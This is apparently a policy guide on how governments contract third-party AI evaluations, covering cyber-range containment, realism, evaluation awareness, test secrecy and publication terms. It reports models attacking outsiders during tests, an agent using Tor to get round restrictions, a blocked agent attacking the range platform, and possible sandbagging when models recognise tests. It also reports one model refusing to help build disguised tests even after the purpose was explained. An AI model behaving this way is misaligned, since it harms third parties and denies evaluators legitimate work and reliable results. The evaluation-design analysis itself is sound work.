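4. **Responsibility.** The Contractor will pay for harm to outsiders that results from its breach of these clauses, up to [amount]. If the Contractor has followed them, the Buyer will pay for harm that results from a setup the Buyer approved, up to [amount].

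The third clause could conflict with a confidentiality agreement between the contractor and the developer. The buyer should have the developer agree to the notice terms before testing starts. Otherwise, the contractor may spend the first hours of an incident asking lawyers whether it can warn the victim.

### Would these terms shut out small evaluators?

Small organisations could reasonably object that they can't afford all this. Watching tests around the clock for a year takes at least five people. At £70,000 each they would cost £350,000, more than the £235,084 that DSIT agreed to pay FutureHouse for its biology evaluations. A large security company can spread that cost over many customers, so strict terms could leave governments dependent on a few suppliers, including some that also work for the developers.

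Governments can avoid much of the cost by fitting the terms to the work. A contractor that writes chemistry questions for government staff to run doesn't need a shutdown drill. One that runs agents for only two weeks needs 336 hours of round-the-clock cover, which would cost about £20,000 at £60 an hour. The contractor could reduce that cost further by running agents only while its staff are at work, if the developer's access period is long enough.

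The buyer can also pay for containment as a separate item and leave it out of the price comparison. Otherwise, a careful small bidder may lose to one that bids less because it does less monitoring.

For the riskiest tests, the government could run a shared environment and let contractors bring their tasks and expertise to it. The government would maintain the network, monitor the runs, keep the logs and accept most of the liability. The sixth lot of the European AI Office's tender is a step toward this arrangement.

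Contractors might have to queue for a shared government environment just before a major release, and staff without security clearance might not get in. One fault could affect every test, much as Irregular's environment contributed to incidents at several developers. UK AISI's incident also shows that a government operator can misjudge the risk. The government should therefore have to pass the same connection checks and shutdown drills as a private host, with an outside specialist as witness. Contractors that can pass those checks on their own machines should remain free to use those machines, so that a fault in the government's environment doesn't stop all testing.

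## How realistic must the environment be, and how can a buyer check?

DSIT asked its suppliers for cyber ranges that resemble what an AI agent would face in a real attack. Most buyers want something similar, but "realistic" can mean three things. The task may resemble real work, such as stealing a firm's customer records rather than solving a puzzle about codes. The environment may resemble real systems, with similar software, size, tools, background traffic and defenders. Or the test may be hard for the model to recognise as a test, so that it behaves as it would outside one.

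An environment can be realistic in one way but not in others. A faithful copy of a hospital network won't pass for a real one if the model's prompt tells it to capture a flag. A model may also treat an invented job at an invented company as real, even though another language model writes every computer's replies.

For a claim about capability, the realism of the task and the systems matters most. A model that breaks into a faithful copy of an office network has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested. Whether the model knew matters mainly when it fails, because it may have held back on purpose.

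Whether the model recognises the test matters much more for a claim about behaviour, such as the claim that a model won't attack outsiders unless told to. A model may behave well only because it noticed the test. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, since a model may attack a target because it thinks the target is imaginary. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, warn that environments can be contrived in many ways, which makes it hard to tell a scheming model from a confused one.

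### What active defenders change

In July 2026 UK AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. By then it had seen a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview complete two undefended ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. The model started both with a foothold in the network.

Defenders could lower such scores a great deal. Suppose an attack takes 40 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting a team that then shuts the attack down. A model that always succeeds on the undefended range would succeed about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). A criminal who attacked 20 firms defended like this could still expect to get into two or three.

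*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the effect of AI defenders by running Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker with and without them. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or a smaller model. On the two more complex networks, the defender had a map, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
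|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended, none with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags with one machine defended, none with all defended |
| One company, about 20 machines | 11 machines taken in about 4 hours | 6 taken in about 12 hours against Opus 4.6; 11 in under 5 hours against the smaller model |
| Two organisations, about 15 machines | Complete takeover after about 48 hours | None taken in about 7 hours against Opus 4.6, or in under 5 hours against the smaller model |

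In the paper's headline result, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but several results in the table are above 55%. A defender on a single machine did little to reduce the attacker's success on the larger network, and the smaller model made no difference at the company.

The zeros also need careful interpretation. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would have stopped a real firm from working. In the test with two organisations, the attacker had far less time when there was a defender, and it took only three machines in the first undefended session of about four hours. The smaller defender also put its firewall rules on its own computer by mistake. The paper credits the network's existing protections, such as strong passwords, with keeping the attacker out.

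Each defender had only one run on the two more complex networks, and some of the authors work for the company that supplied those networks. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so it may have been unusually easy to detect.

Adding defences can give an attacker a new way in. At the company, Opus 4.6 changed the administrators' passwords but left the default password on the monitoring software. That software had recorded the commands that set the new passwords, and the attacker read the passwords there. A range without monitoring software can't have this weakness.

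A buyer that wants to know how defenders affect the results should order several runs with them and several without, all of equal length. A defence should count as successful only if the firm's email and other services keep working.

UK AISI's hardest range is closer to a real target but still has no human defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted attack route. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run.

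Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for attacks or responding to them. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The result therefore can't show whether the models would avoid detection on a live network.

It does support a narrower claim. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. That claim doesn't depend on whether the model can avoid human defenders.

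There is less evidence about noise, the ordinary activity and false alerts that surround a real attack. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders and human operators over 134 episodes. The humans were best at avoiding false alerts. One automated defender, labelled "w/ Noise", had a 94% probability of waiting. It kept the cost of defence down but let the attacker reach part of the network in some episodes. A quiet range may make defenders look better than they would be at a busy firm. But the experiment compared defenders, so it doesn't show how much noise would change an attacking model's score.

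### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes some early signs. Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identify their exact purpose.

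*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four models mentioned that they might be in a test. Each played a research assistant at an AI company, while another model simulated the user and the computer's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so they may have missed its suspicions.

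Models also saw two transcripts, one from a test and one from UK AISI staff's real use of a coding assistant, and were asked which was the test. When both involved ordinary work, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models identified the test much more easily when it involved research that a model might sabotage, and they often gave the unusual sensitivity of the situation as their reason.

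The researchers had removed most signs of a test from the environment, but the task itself still showed that it was a test. This may be unavoidable, but it matters less if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every model it could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore carries information about whether a prompt is a test, though this doesn't prove that the models act on it. A contractor needs access to a model's internals to repeat the measurement.

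Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that the developers use different measures. Some are based on the model's internal activity and others on what it writes or does. A buyer should therefore check what each percentage counts before comparing figures from two developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

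Many signs of a test come from careless construction. Souly and colleagues found that without detailed guidance, the simulating model invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. Other signs come from the evaluator's own systems. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators. It also worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research, although staff had tried to hide such information.

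Models also mistake real systems for tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, while on the real internet, took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the systems were staged. It also distrusted genuine security certificates because it didn't recognise their issuers. So removing every sign of a test from a range doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise a real system.

### Does recognising the test change the result?

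Souly and colleagues measured recognition but not its effect. The replays that Anthropic and UK AISI ran after the 2026 incidents came closer to measuring that effect, because they varied the evidence that a target was real or off limits. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when given such evidence, but Mythos 5 kept attacking. The effect therefore seems to vary between models, and a buyer can't use an awareness rate to correct a score.

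A contractor can measure how much recognising a test changes a particular model's behaviour by running the model on two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the model attacks outsiders in 2% of the obvious tests and 15% of the disguised ones, its good record in other obvious tests is not very reassuring. If the rate is about 15% in both, recognition probably matters little for this behaviour.

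The same comparison can also help measure capability. A model that does much worse when the test is obvious may be holding back, and the contractor should investigate before reporting a low score. The two versions have to be equally difficult, so the contractor should change only the signs that the model is being tested and keep the network and tools the same.

### Between open internet and full isolation

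Real attackers use the internet to look things up, download tools and contact victims. Giving an agent the same access is realistic but puts outsiders at risk, as in UK AISI's July test. Isolating the agent protects them, but it may lower the score if the agent can't get a tool that a real attacker would have. The lack of a connection may also suggest to the model that it is in a test.

Models can score highly without internet access. Models tested by UK AISI solved Zero Energy with the internet switched off. Internet access can also inflate a score. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, agents captured 19 of 27 flags in a commercial training range, but they had found published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags as legitimate.

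Several designs fall between the two extremes.

| Design | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered access to chosen websites | Current information and tools | Anything that needs an upload, an account or an unlisted site |
| Recorded copies of websites | Reading and research, identical in every run | Pages that nobody recorded, live searches and recent changes |
| Simulated services, such as a private email server | Attacks that involve sending or publishing something | The full detail of the real service, and the reactions of real people |
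| An environment that a language model simulates | Almost any scenario, with no real action possible | Reliable technical detail, and proof that an attack would work |
| Real software on a closed network | Real code with real weaknesses | The users and data of a working organisation |
| A staging copy of a live system | The organisation's actual configuration | Live users and traffic |

Filtered internet access leaves some risk, because an agent may be able to send messages through a permitted site. During UK AISI's incident, an agent used the Tor anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. A contractor can reduce the risk by giving the agent recorded pages instead, but recordings go out of date, and a missing page may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

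Simulated services would have suited the test in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The model had found instructions for the fictional firm's staff to install a package that didn't exist, so it created one under that name. If the range had included a private copy of the package registry, the model could have published the package there and waited for the firm's simulated computers to install it. The evaluator would have learned whether the attack worked without exposing anyone outside the range to the package.

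Environments simulated by a language model are most useful for studying behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which every action was simulated, so no attack could reach a real person. But in the institute's October simulations, GPT-6 Astra usually recognised the tool responses as fabricated. Results from simulated environments are also weak evidence of capability, since the simulating model might simulate success for an attack that would fail on a real computer.

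Irregular's *FrontierCyber* takes the opposite approach and puts real systems into a controlled environment. Irregular argues that tests with known solutions are repeatable but limited to planted or documented weaknesses, while searches for weaknesses in the wild are hard to compare across models. This is plausible, but Irregular sells evaluations and so has an interest in saying it. The contract should also say who will tell the software's maker if a model finds a new flaw in real software.

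UK AISI staff spent two weeks on a defensive exercise, using several frontier models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A contractor could rarely use such a copy for an attack test, because few organisations would hand over a copy of their systems.

For most cyber tests, a sensible starting point is a closed network with local copies of common tools, recorded documentation and simulated versions of any service that accepts input. After its July incident, AISI decided to require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

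The buyer can use the records of blocked requests to judge how much isolation lowers the score. If 30 of 100 runs stall after the agent fails to download the same tool, the score is probably too low. The contractor can add the tool and repeat those runs. If the agents rarely ask for anything outside the range, opening the network probably wouldn't raise the score much.

### Turning realism into requirements

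If a contract requires a "representative" network, the contractor is left to decide what it should represent. The buyer should attach a list of the conditions to match, such as how many machines the network has, how old the software is and how quickly the defenders respond. Each condition needs a source, for example the records of real firms or the buyer's own threat model.

People who investigate real break-ins can then compare the range with a few past cases. They need to inspect the finished range as well as its design. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), UK AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Even so, a faulty setting gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already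 had a foothold. The next version will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold.

Human testers can reveal problems that a review misses. The buyer should choose people who test real firms' security, then compare their times and methods on the range with those on their recent jobs. If they usually need three days to reach a firm's main database but reach this one in two hours, the range is probably too easy. The contractor should also ask them what looked unrealistic. But professional testers usually have a client's permission and follow rules, so their habits may differ from a criminal's.

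The contractor can measure how recognisable the test is with the two methods that Souly and colleagues used. One is to show a judge a test transcript and a real one and ask which is the test. The other is to ask the model, after test runs and after real work, whether it has just been in a test. If it says yes after 70% of the tests but also after 65% of the real work, its answers barely distinguish the two.

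Details of these checks can distort the result:

- Both transcripts in a pair should come from the same model, because judges may otherwise compare writing styles. In Souly and colleagues' comparison, the real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, even when the test transcripts came from another model.
- The contractor should remove confidential details from both sets in the same way, or the gaps will show which transcript is real.
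- A judge that is right far less than half the time can tell the transcripts apart but has the labels the wrong way round, so a very low score is also a failure.
- Some test software rewinds the conversation when the model becomes suspicious. The report should count suspicion in the abandoned versions too, because the final one may look more convincing than the test really was.

The contractor should also disclose the environment's known gaps and say how each may affect the score. Some gaps make an attack harder in one way and easier in another. For example, a network without cloud systems has fewer ways in, but it is also simpler to navigate.

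### A specification for an office network

Suppose a government wants to know whether an inexperienced criminal could use a model to steal tax records from an accountancy firm with 40 staff. The firm and the numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy the tax records to a machine that stands in for the criminal's server | Investigators compare the task with three real break-ins |
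| Starting point | One stolen email password and no other access | A tester without the password fails to reach any internal machine |
| Systems | 40 staff computers and 3 servers, with software as old as that of five real firms | An automatic inventory |
| Ordinary activity | Scripted staff who log in, send email and edit files in office hours | A comparison with a real firm's hourly records |
| Defences | Antivirus software and a technician who reads alerts and can disconnect machines | Staged break-ins, with the response timed |
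| False alerts | About 20 a day, mixed with the real ones | A count from the alert records |
| Working business | Email and files available for 99% of office hours | Failures that the scripted staff record |
| Attacker's tools | Local copies of common tools, recorded documentation and simulated email | A list of anything the human testers missed |
| Signs of a test | Judges identify the test transcript in 92 to 108 of 200 pairs | The judges' answers and the transcripts |
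| Known gaps | No cloud services, phone calls or physical access | A signed list in the final report |

If the judges are right in 108 of 200 pairs, the buyer can be 95% confident that their true accuracy is no higher than about 60%. This check matters less than the others because the claim is about capability. A buyer short of money could drop it, but a failure would then be harder to interpret.

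The contractor should score a run from network records rather than the model's account of what it did. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen did this on a defended office-type network, using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors.

The technician is likely to be one of the larger costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. At 15 hours a run, 20 defended runs need 300 hours of a technician's time, or £18,000 at £60 an hour. If one technician watched five runs at once, the cost would fall to about a fifth of that. This might also be more realistic, because a small firm's outside IT company often looks after many other clients.

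The contractor should also run the range 20 times without the technician. Suppose the model gets the records in 18 of those runs but in only 6 of the runs with the technician. The government would learn that the model has most of the skills it needs and that an attentive technician often stops it. The result without the technician matters more for a firm where nobody reads the alerts.

### Should the evaluator deceive the model?

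Every range is partly fictional. The accountancy firm doesn't exist, its staff are scripts and its tax records are invented. This does little harm as long as the model can't reach anything outside the range.

False statements about the limits of the environment are more dangerous than an invented firm, as Anthropic's incorrect prompts showed. A model that mistakes reality for a simulation may attack real people, while the opposite mistake hurts nobody outside the test. The contract should therefore allow an invented firm but require every statement about network access, permissions and forbidden targets to be true.

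Such statements do little harm in a capability test, even if they reveal to the model that it is being tested, and the prompt can describe the job as an authorised security test. Human testers also receive written limits, so the limits alone don't make the task unrealistic. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to add similar limits after a blocked agent began to attack the platform that ran the range.

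The objection is stronger for tests of behaviour. If a test is meant to measure whether a model will attack outsiders when it hasn't been told not to, an explicit ban changes what the test measures. The evaluator then has a good reason to leave the ban out and make the outsiders look real, but should do so only in an environment where every outsider is simulated.

Even safe deception may cause problems over time. If developers train models on many realistic tests, or on published accounts of them, the models may learn to assume that a convincing target is usually fake. Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning about the date shows how dangerous that assumption could be, although nobody has shown that earlier tests caused the mistake.

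AI models can also refuse to help build tests that are disguised as real use. When a UK AISI researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help make test transcripts look more like real use, it refused because this would mean tricking other models. It agreed after the researcher explained why the work mattered, but the early version of Opus 4.5 still refused after an explanation. A contractor that plans to build disguised tests with AI should check that its tools will do the work before it promises a delivery date.

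## Who may see the tests, the model and the results?

The parties to an evaluation have different things to protect. The buyer wants to keep the test out of AI training data so that the next model can't learn the answers. Some tests also contain hazardous or classified information that could harm the public if it leaked. The developer wants to protect its unreleased model and the methods behind it. The findings may embarrass the developer or the government, or show criminals what a model could do for them.

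A clause that makes "all information" confidential suits none of these secrets well, because they need protection for different lengths of time. A launch date stops being secret within weeks, while instructions for making a virus more dangerous should never become public.

### Test questions and who owns them

The European Commission asked bidders for the AI Office's tender to develop evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", to avoid falsely high scores from models trained on the tests. For example, suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of 100 tasks, and its developer then unknowingly trains it on 25 of them. If it now solves all 25 and still solves 40% of the rest, its score rises to 55% (25 + 0.4 × 75), although it is no better at new tasks. The contractors will also use public tests, which outsiders can check but developers may have trained on.

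Owning a test lets the buyer control who copies it. Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2021), the standard British terms for RM6200 orders, give the buyer ownership of anything new the supplier creates. The supplier may use the new material only for the job and only until the contract ends. The supplier keeps whatever it owned before, but grants the buyer a permanent licence to use and change it. DSIT's orders cite slightly earlier versions of these terms, so some details may differ.

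A contractor that adapts its old tasks may still be free to sell the originals to a developer. The buyer should ask for a list of reused material and insist on new tasks where secrecy matters.

UK AISI has varied the standard terms at least once. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), an order for work by the AI company Faculty, gives the institute ownership but lets Faculty reuse the material indefinitely. Faculty must give notice each time, and the institute may refuse with "reasonable justification". These terms help a supplier that wants to build on its own software, but the parties could disagree about what is reasonable. A clearer rule would let the contractor reuse the harness freely but forbid any reuse of the tasks or answers.

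Protection varies between orders. Two months earlier, DSIT had hired Faculty to survey AI safeguards under an order with no special terms and no security schedule among its listed documents. A survey may need less protection than a test. The order for Rethink Priorities' "private" capture-the-flag exercises includes the security schedule but also names a subcontractor, so staff at another organisation may have seen the tasks.

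British buyers must also watch for terms that favour openness. A newer model schedule, *Mid Tier Schedule 06 Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), includes guidance for buyers that plan to publish new material under an open licence. Open publication is a good default for software the public has paid for, but it would ruin a test that has to stay secret.

Even if the buyer owns the tests, the people who wrote them will remember them and could leak them. DSIT (2025) bought outside evaluations for UK AISI through a fund that presumably involved many test writers. A buyer can limit the damage from any one leak by letting each writer see only their own tasks.

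When a contract ends, the standard British terms require the supplier to delete or return government data promptly, unless the law requires it to keep copies. They also require the supplier to keep full records of "everything to do with the Contract" for seven years. Both rules could apply to a log of a model solving a secret task. The contract should say that the buyer takes the tasks, answers and logs, and that the contractor then deletes its copies and keeps only its accounts and correspondence. The buyer will still have its copy if someone has to investigate an incident later.

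### Hazardous and classified knowledge

In a biology test, the marking scheme may be more dangerous than the questions, because it explains how to get past the steps where novices fail. The model's answers may be even more dangerous, particularly if the developer has reduced the model's safeguards. The contractor should therefore store the model's answers as securely as the test.

Government classification rules may not protect a hazardous marking scheme. An expert could write one entirely from published papers, so nothing in it would be classified, even though collecting the information in one place could save an attacker months of work. The contract needs its own category for such material. It could require experts to mark answers on computers with no internet connection, and allow only the buyer to keep a copy once the work is complete.

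Contractors may need security clearance to work with classified threat models. UK AISI tells job applicants that the lower levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually ten. If the same rules apply to contractors, most staff of a supplier in San Francisco or Seattle could not qualify. The institute does not require vetting for every role, and a buyer can likewise exempt some contractors. For example, uncleared engineers could build an ordinary office network, and cleared officials could add the details that come from intelligence.

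The order itself may still reveal why the government wants the tasks. If a government asks for 20 tasks about one model of water-pump controller, the contractor can guess that somebody is attacking that controller. The government could hide its interest by ordering tasks on several controllers, but it would then pay for tasks it doesn't need.

Vetting is also weak evidence that a contractor's computers are secure or its staff careful. The standard British terms require vetted staff and let the buyer reject individuals, but a cleared expert can still paste a secret question into a public chatbot. The contract should explicitly forbid this, much as DSIT's order for the infrastructure range kept task details away from models that log conversations.

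### The developer's secrets

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving an evaluator access to a developer's model, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the job ends. The report, from the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It divides the remedies into technical, procedural and contractual ones and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

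Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards used in other industries, such as logging every file an evaluator opens and having evaluators read documents in supervised rooms. These measures protect the public as well as the developer, because an evaluator who has studied the misuse filters knows their weaknesses, and a criminal could use that knowledge to get past the filters in the released product.

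According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, which reproduces the text, the EU's AI Act also requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, national security, legal proceedings and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. This probably covers contractors who help the AI Office with enforcement. The Commission could plausibly rely on the same article to keep its tests secret, because a test is less effective if developers know the questions.

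Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to delete it as soon as they no longer need it. An evaluator can't keep a developer's technical documents in case they help with a later model. But authorities could need the data for years, because the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine.

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, experts whom the Commission appoints must also keep sensitive information secret, intact and available to the Commission. An expert therefore could not promise a developer to withhold such information from the Commission. The Commission can end the appointment of an expert who does not protect the information adequately.

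Developers may claim that too much of their information is confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency rules by calling basic functions of their systems proprietary. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and briefly describe everything it has blacked out. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Other buyers could put the same rule in their access agreements with developers.

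### Secret tests on the developer's computers

Unless the developer has published the model's weights, the model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the test questions and the model's answers all pass through them. If the model solves a task, the developer receives a worked solution.

The developer may train a model on the test by accident. Its systems may log requests automatically, and another team may later use the logs as training data. Misuse filters can make this more likely if they save suspicious requests for staff to review, because almost every request in a chemical weapons test is suspicious.

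If the contractor grades answers with a second developer's model, that developer also receives the questions and the marking scheme. The contractor can avoid this by running a downloaded model on its own machines.

| Remedy | What happens to the test | What happens to the model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-retention terms | The developer processes it but promises not to keep it | It stays with the developer | The buyer can hardly check the promise |
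| Government-hosted inference | It stays with the government | The government runs a copy | The developer must trust the government with its weights |
| Secure enclave | It enters a sealed part of a computer that neither side can read | It enters the same sealed part | Both sides must trust the hardware and the program inside |
| Computation on encrypted data | The developer's computers process it without decrypting it | It stays with the developer | Far too slow for large models |

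No-retention terms should forbid the developer from storing, reading or training on the test, and should exempt the test from misuse reviews. The developer can still record how many requests it receives and when, which investigators would need to know after an incident. The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging, but other buyers have to negotiate for this.

A buyer can check for leaks by putting invented facts into some tasks, such as the name of a chemical that doesn't exist, and asking later models about them. A model that can supply the name has almost certainly been exposed to the test, though failing to supply it doesn't rule out exposure.

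The buyer can also hold some tasks in reserve to detect leaks. Suppose it picks 40 of 200 tasks at random and never runs them on a developer's computers. If a later model solves 80% of the 160 used tasks but only 50% of the reserve, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A gap between 80% and 70% could easily be chance, so a reserve of this size detects only large leaks. Running the reserve also exposes it, so the buyer has to keep paying for new tasks.

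A government that hosts the model protects its test but puts the developer's weights at risk of theft. Stolen weights could harm the developer much more than a leaked test would harm the government. Government hosting works better for models that anyone can download, because their weights are already public. When NIST looked for a company to host these models, it wanted one that would keep no data from the tests.

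A secure enclave appears to protect both sides, because the processor isolates the program and its data from the computer's owner and can prove which program is running. But Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still need all parties to be online at once, and that privacy tools in general must become more efficient at large computations. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that the developer had tested the right model, but a developer that ran the test would still see the questions.

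Even with a perfect enclave, releasing only the score would prevent anyone from reading the transcripts to find broken tasks or shortcuts, while releasing the transcripts too might reveal the developer's secrets. Enclaves therefore suit short questions with clear answers better than a cyber exercise in which an agent works for hours on a simulated network.

### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that organisations can't share with each other. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous evaluation even when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The partners will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving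 Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that PySyft lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy.

Protecting a developer's data from an evaluator doesn't necessarily protect the evaluator's test questions from the developer. For example, if the developer checks each request before running it on its own machines, it will see the questions.

The agreement is for research, and NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The only use it gives as an example is measuring how much AI helps people at work, which is less sensitive than testing for dangerous capabilities. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's news included the agreement but no results from it. A buyer could pay for a trial of the technique but shouldn't yet rely on it for a major evaluation. For most tests of unpublished models, no-retention terms and a reserve of unused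 tasks are the practical choice.

### Who decides what to publish?

DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), the order for RAND Europe's study of critical infrastructure, contains unusually detailed terms on publication. RAND prepares a redacted version for the public and a complete one for the government, and agrees the redactions with DSIT before the final draft. DSIT owns the work and decides whether and how to publish it. The same terms would suit a model evaluation, although this study isn't one.

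Such terms let officials withhold an accurate report because it is inconvenient. The standard British terms also let the buyer end a contract immediately if the supplier embarrasses it or reduces public trust in it. The clause covers suppliers of every kind, and there is no sign that DSIT has used it against an evaluator. Still, it might make an evaluator whose results contradicted a minister hesitate to speak. The buyer could promise not to end a contract over accurate statements about published results.

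Developers may also want to review the report. They can correct errors, such as a wrong version number, and point out trade secrets that the evaluator didn't recognise. But they can also delay the report until after a launch, or argue for milder wording. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's October review of its risk report, but METR wrote the review knowing that Anthropic could make them.

The buyer can limit these effects in the access agreement. The agreement might give the developer ten working days to identify factual errors and specific secrets, but no right to change the conclusions. The government should receive the complete findings immediately, since it may need to act before the review ends. The published report should state that the developer reviewed it and what changes the developer requested.

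What the public sees also depends on whose model it is. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that by May 2026 CAISI had evaluated some models that remained unreleased. NIST's news list includes only a handful of evaluations, most of them of Chinese models with published weights, which NIST can test and discuss without an agreement with the developer. For work on security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, CAISI referred readers to the companies' own posts about the improvements they had made, which may not have covered problems the companies left unfixed.

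In Europe, a secret test could become evidence against a developer, which has a right to defend itself. Under the implementing regulation, the developer gets redacted copies of the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings. Lawyers and technical experts whom the developer hires from outside can normally see the full file, though possibly only at the Commission's premises. They may not show the developer the documents, and they must tell the Commission if they join the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

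The Commission's internal documents are exempt from disclosure, but it is unclear whether a contractor's test counts as an internal document. If it does, the developer may have to answer a finding without being able to check the test for faulty tasks; otherwise, the developer's experts may see the questions. The Commission would do better to show the test to the developer's outside experts, because a court may give little weight to a result that the developer's side could not examine.

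### How outsiders can check a secret test

In the joint testing exercise by public bodies from several countries, researchers found that a wrong file name had caused failures in a public benchmark. Anyone could have found the mistake because the benchmark was public. A similar mistake in a secret test may go unnoticed for years, because outsiders can't repeat the test and the few people who can read it may have written it. Publishing everything would let outsiders replicate the test, but it could also spoil the test and spread hazardous knowledge.

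To preserve evidence for a later dispute, an independent body can hold a sealed copy of the tasks, software and logs in escrow and open it under conditions the parties agreed in advance. The buyer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. The fingerprint costs almost nothing, and the parties can later use it to prove that nobody has replaced the tasks, but not to prove that the tasks were good.

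A second evaluator can check the first evaluator's results. It needs the tasks, the logs and access to the same version of the model, so the first contract and the developer's consent must both allow these to be shared. Each additional person who sees the material makes a leak more likely, but the check is worth that risk when the result might stop a product launch.

Delayed publication suits tests that will become too easy for models. UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best models would be able to complete tasks eight times as long as they can now in about 14 months. The buyer could publish such tasks after 18 months, when they would have lost most of their value for testing, provided they reveal no flaw that still needs fixing. A delay does not make hazardous biology questions safe to publish, because they stay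 dangerous after models have learned to answer them.

The public can have a summary much sooner. It should give the number of tasks and attempts, the effort spent on elicitation, the level of access and the uncertainty, none of which reveals the questions. It should also mark each redaction and give the reason, such as "a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed". Readers can't check the results from a summary, but they can judge how much was tested and how much was withheld.

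### Who might receive what

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that, under the Act, sensitive material about a model goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of what the developer used for training. A buyer could share evaluation material in a similar way. The table is an illustration and doesn't come from a published contract.

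| Recipient | Tests | Model | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Everything | The access that the developer has granted | Full records and report |
| Contractor | The tasks it writes or runs, with classified parts for cleared staff only | Temporary accounts for named staff | Full records until the buyer has taken a copy |
| Developer | Subject areas and a few sample tasks, plus anything its computers process | Its own model | Main findings, details of urgent dangers and a draft to check for errors |
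| Other governments | Selected tasks, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing, unless the developer agrees | A confidential summary, and urgent warnings at once |
| Public | Harmless tasks that the buyer no longer uses | The released version, if there is one | A summary with stated redactions |

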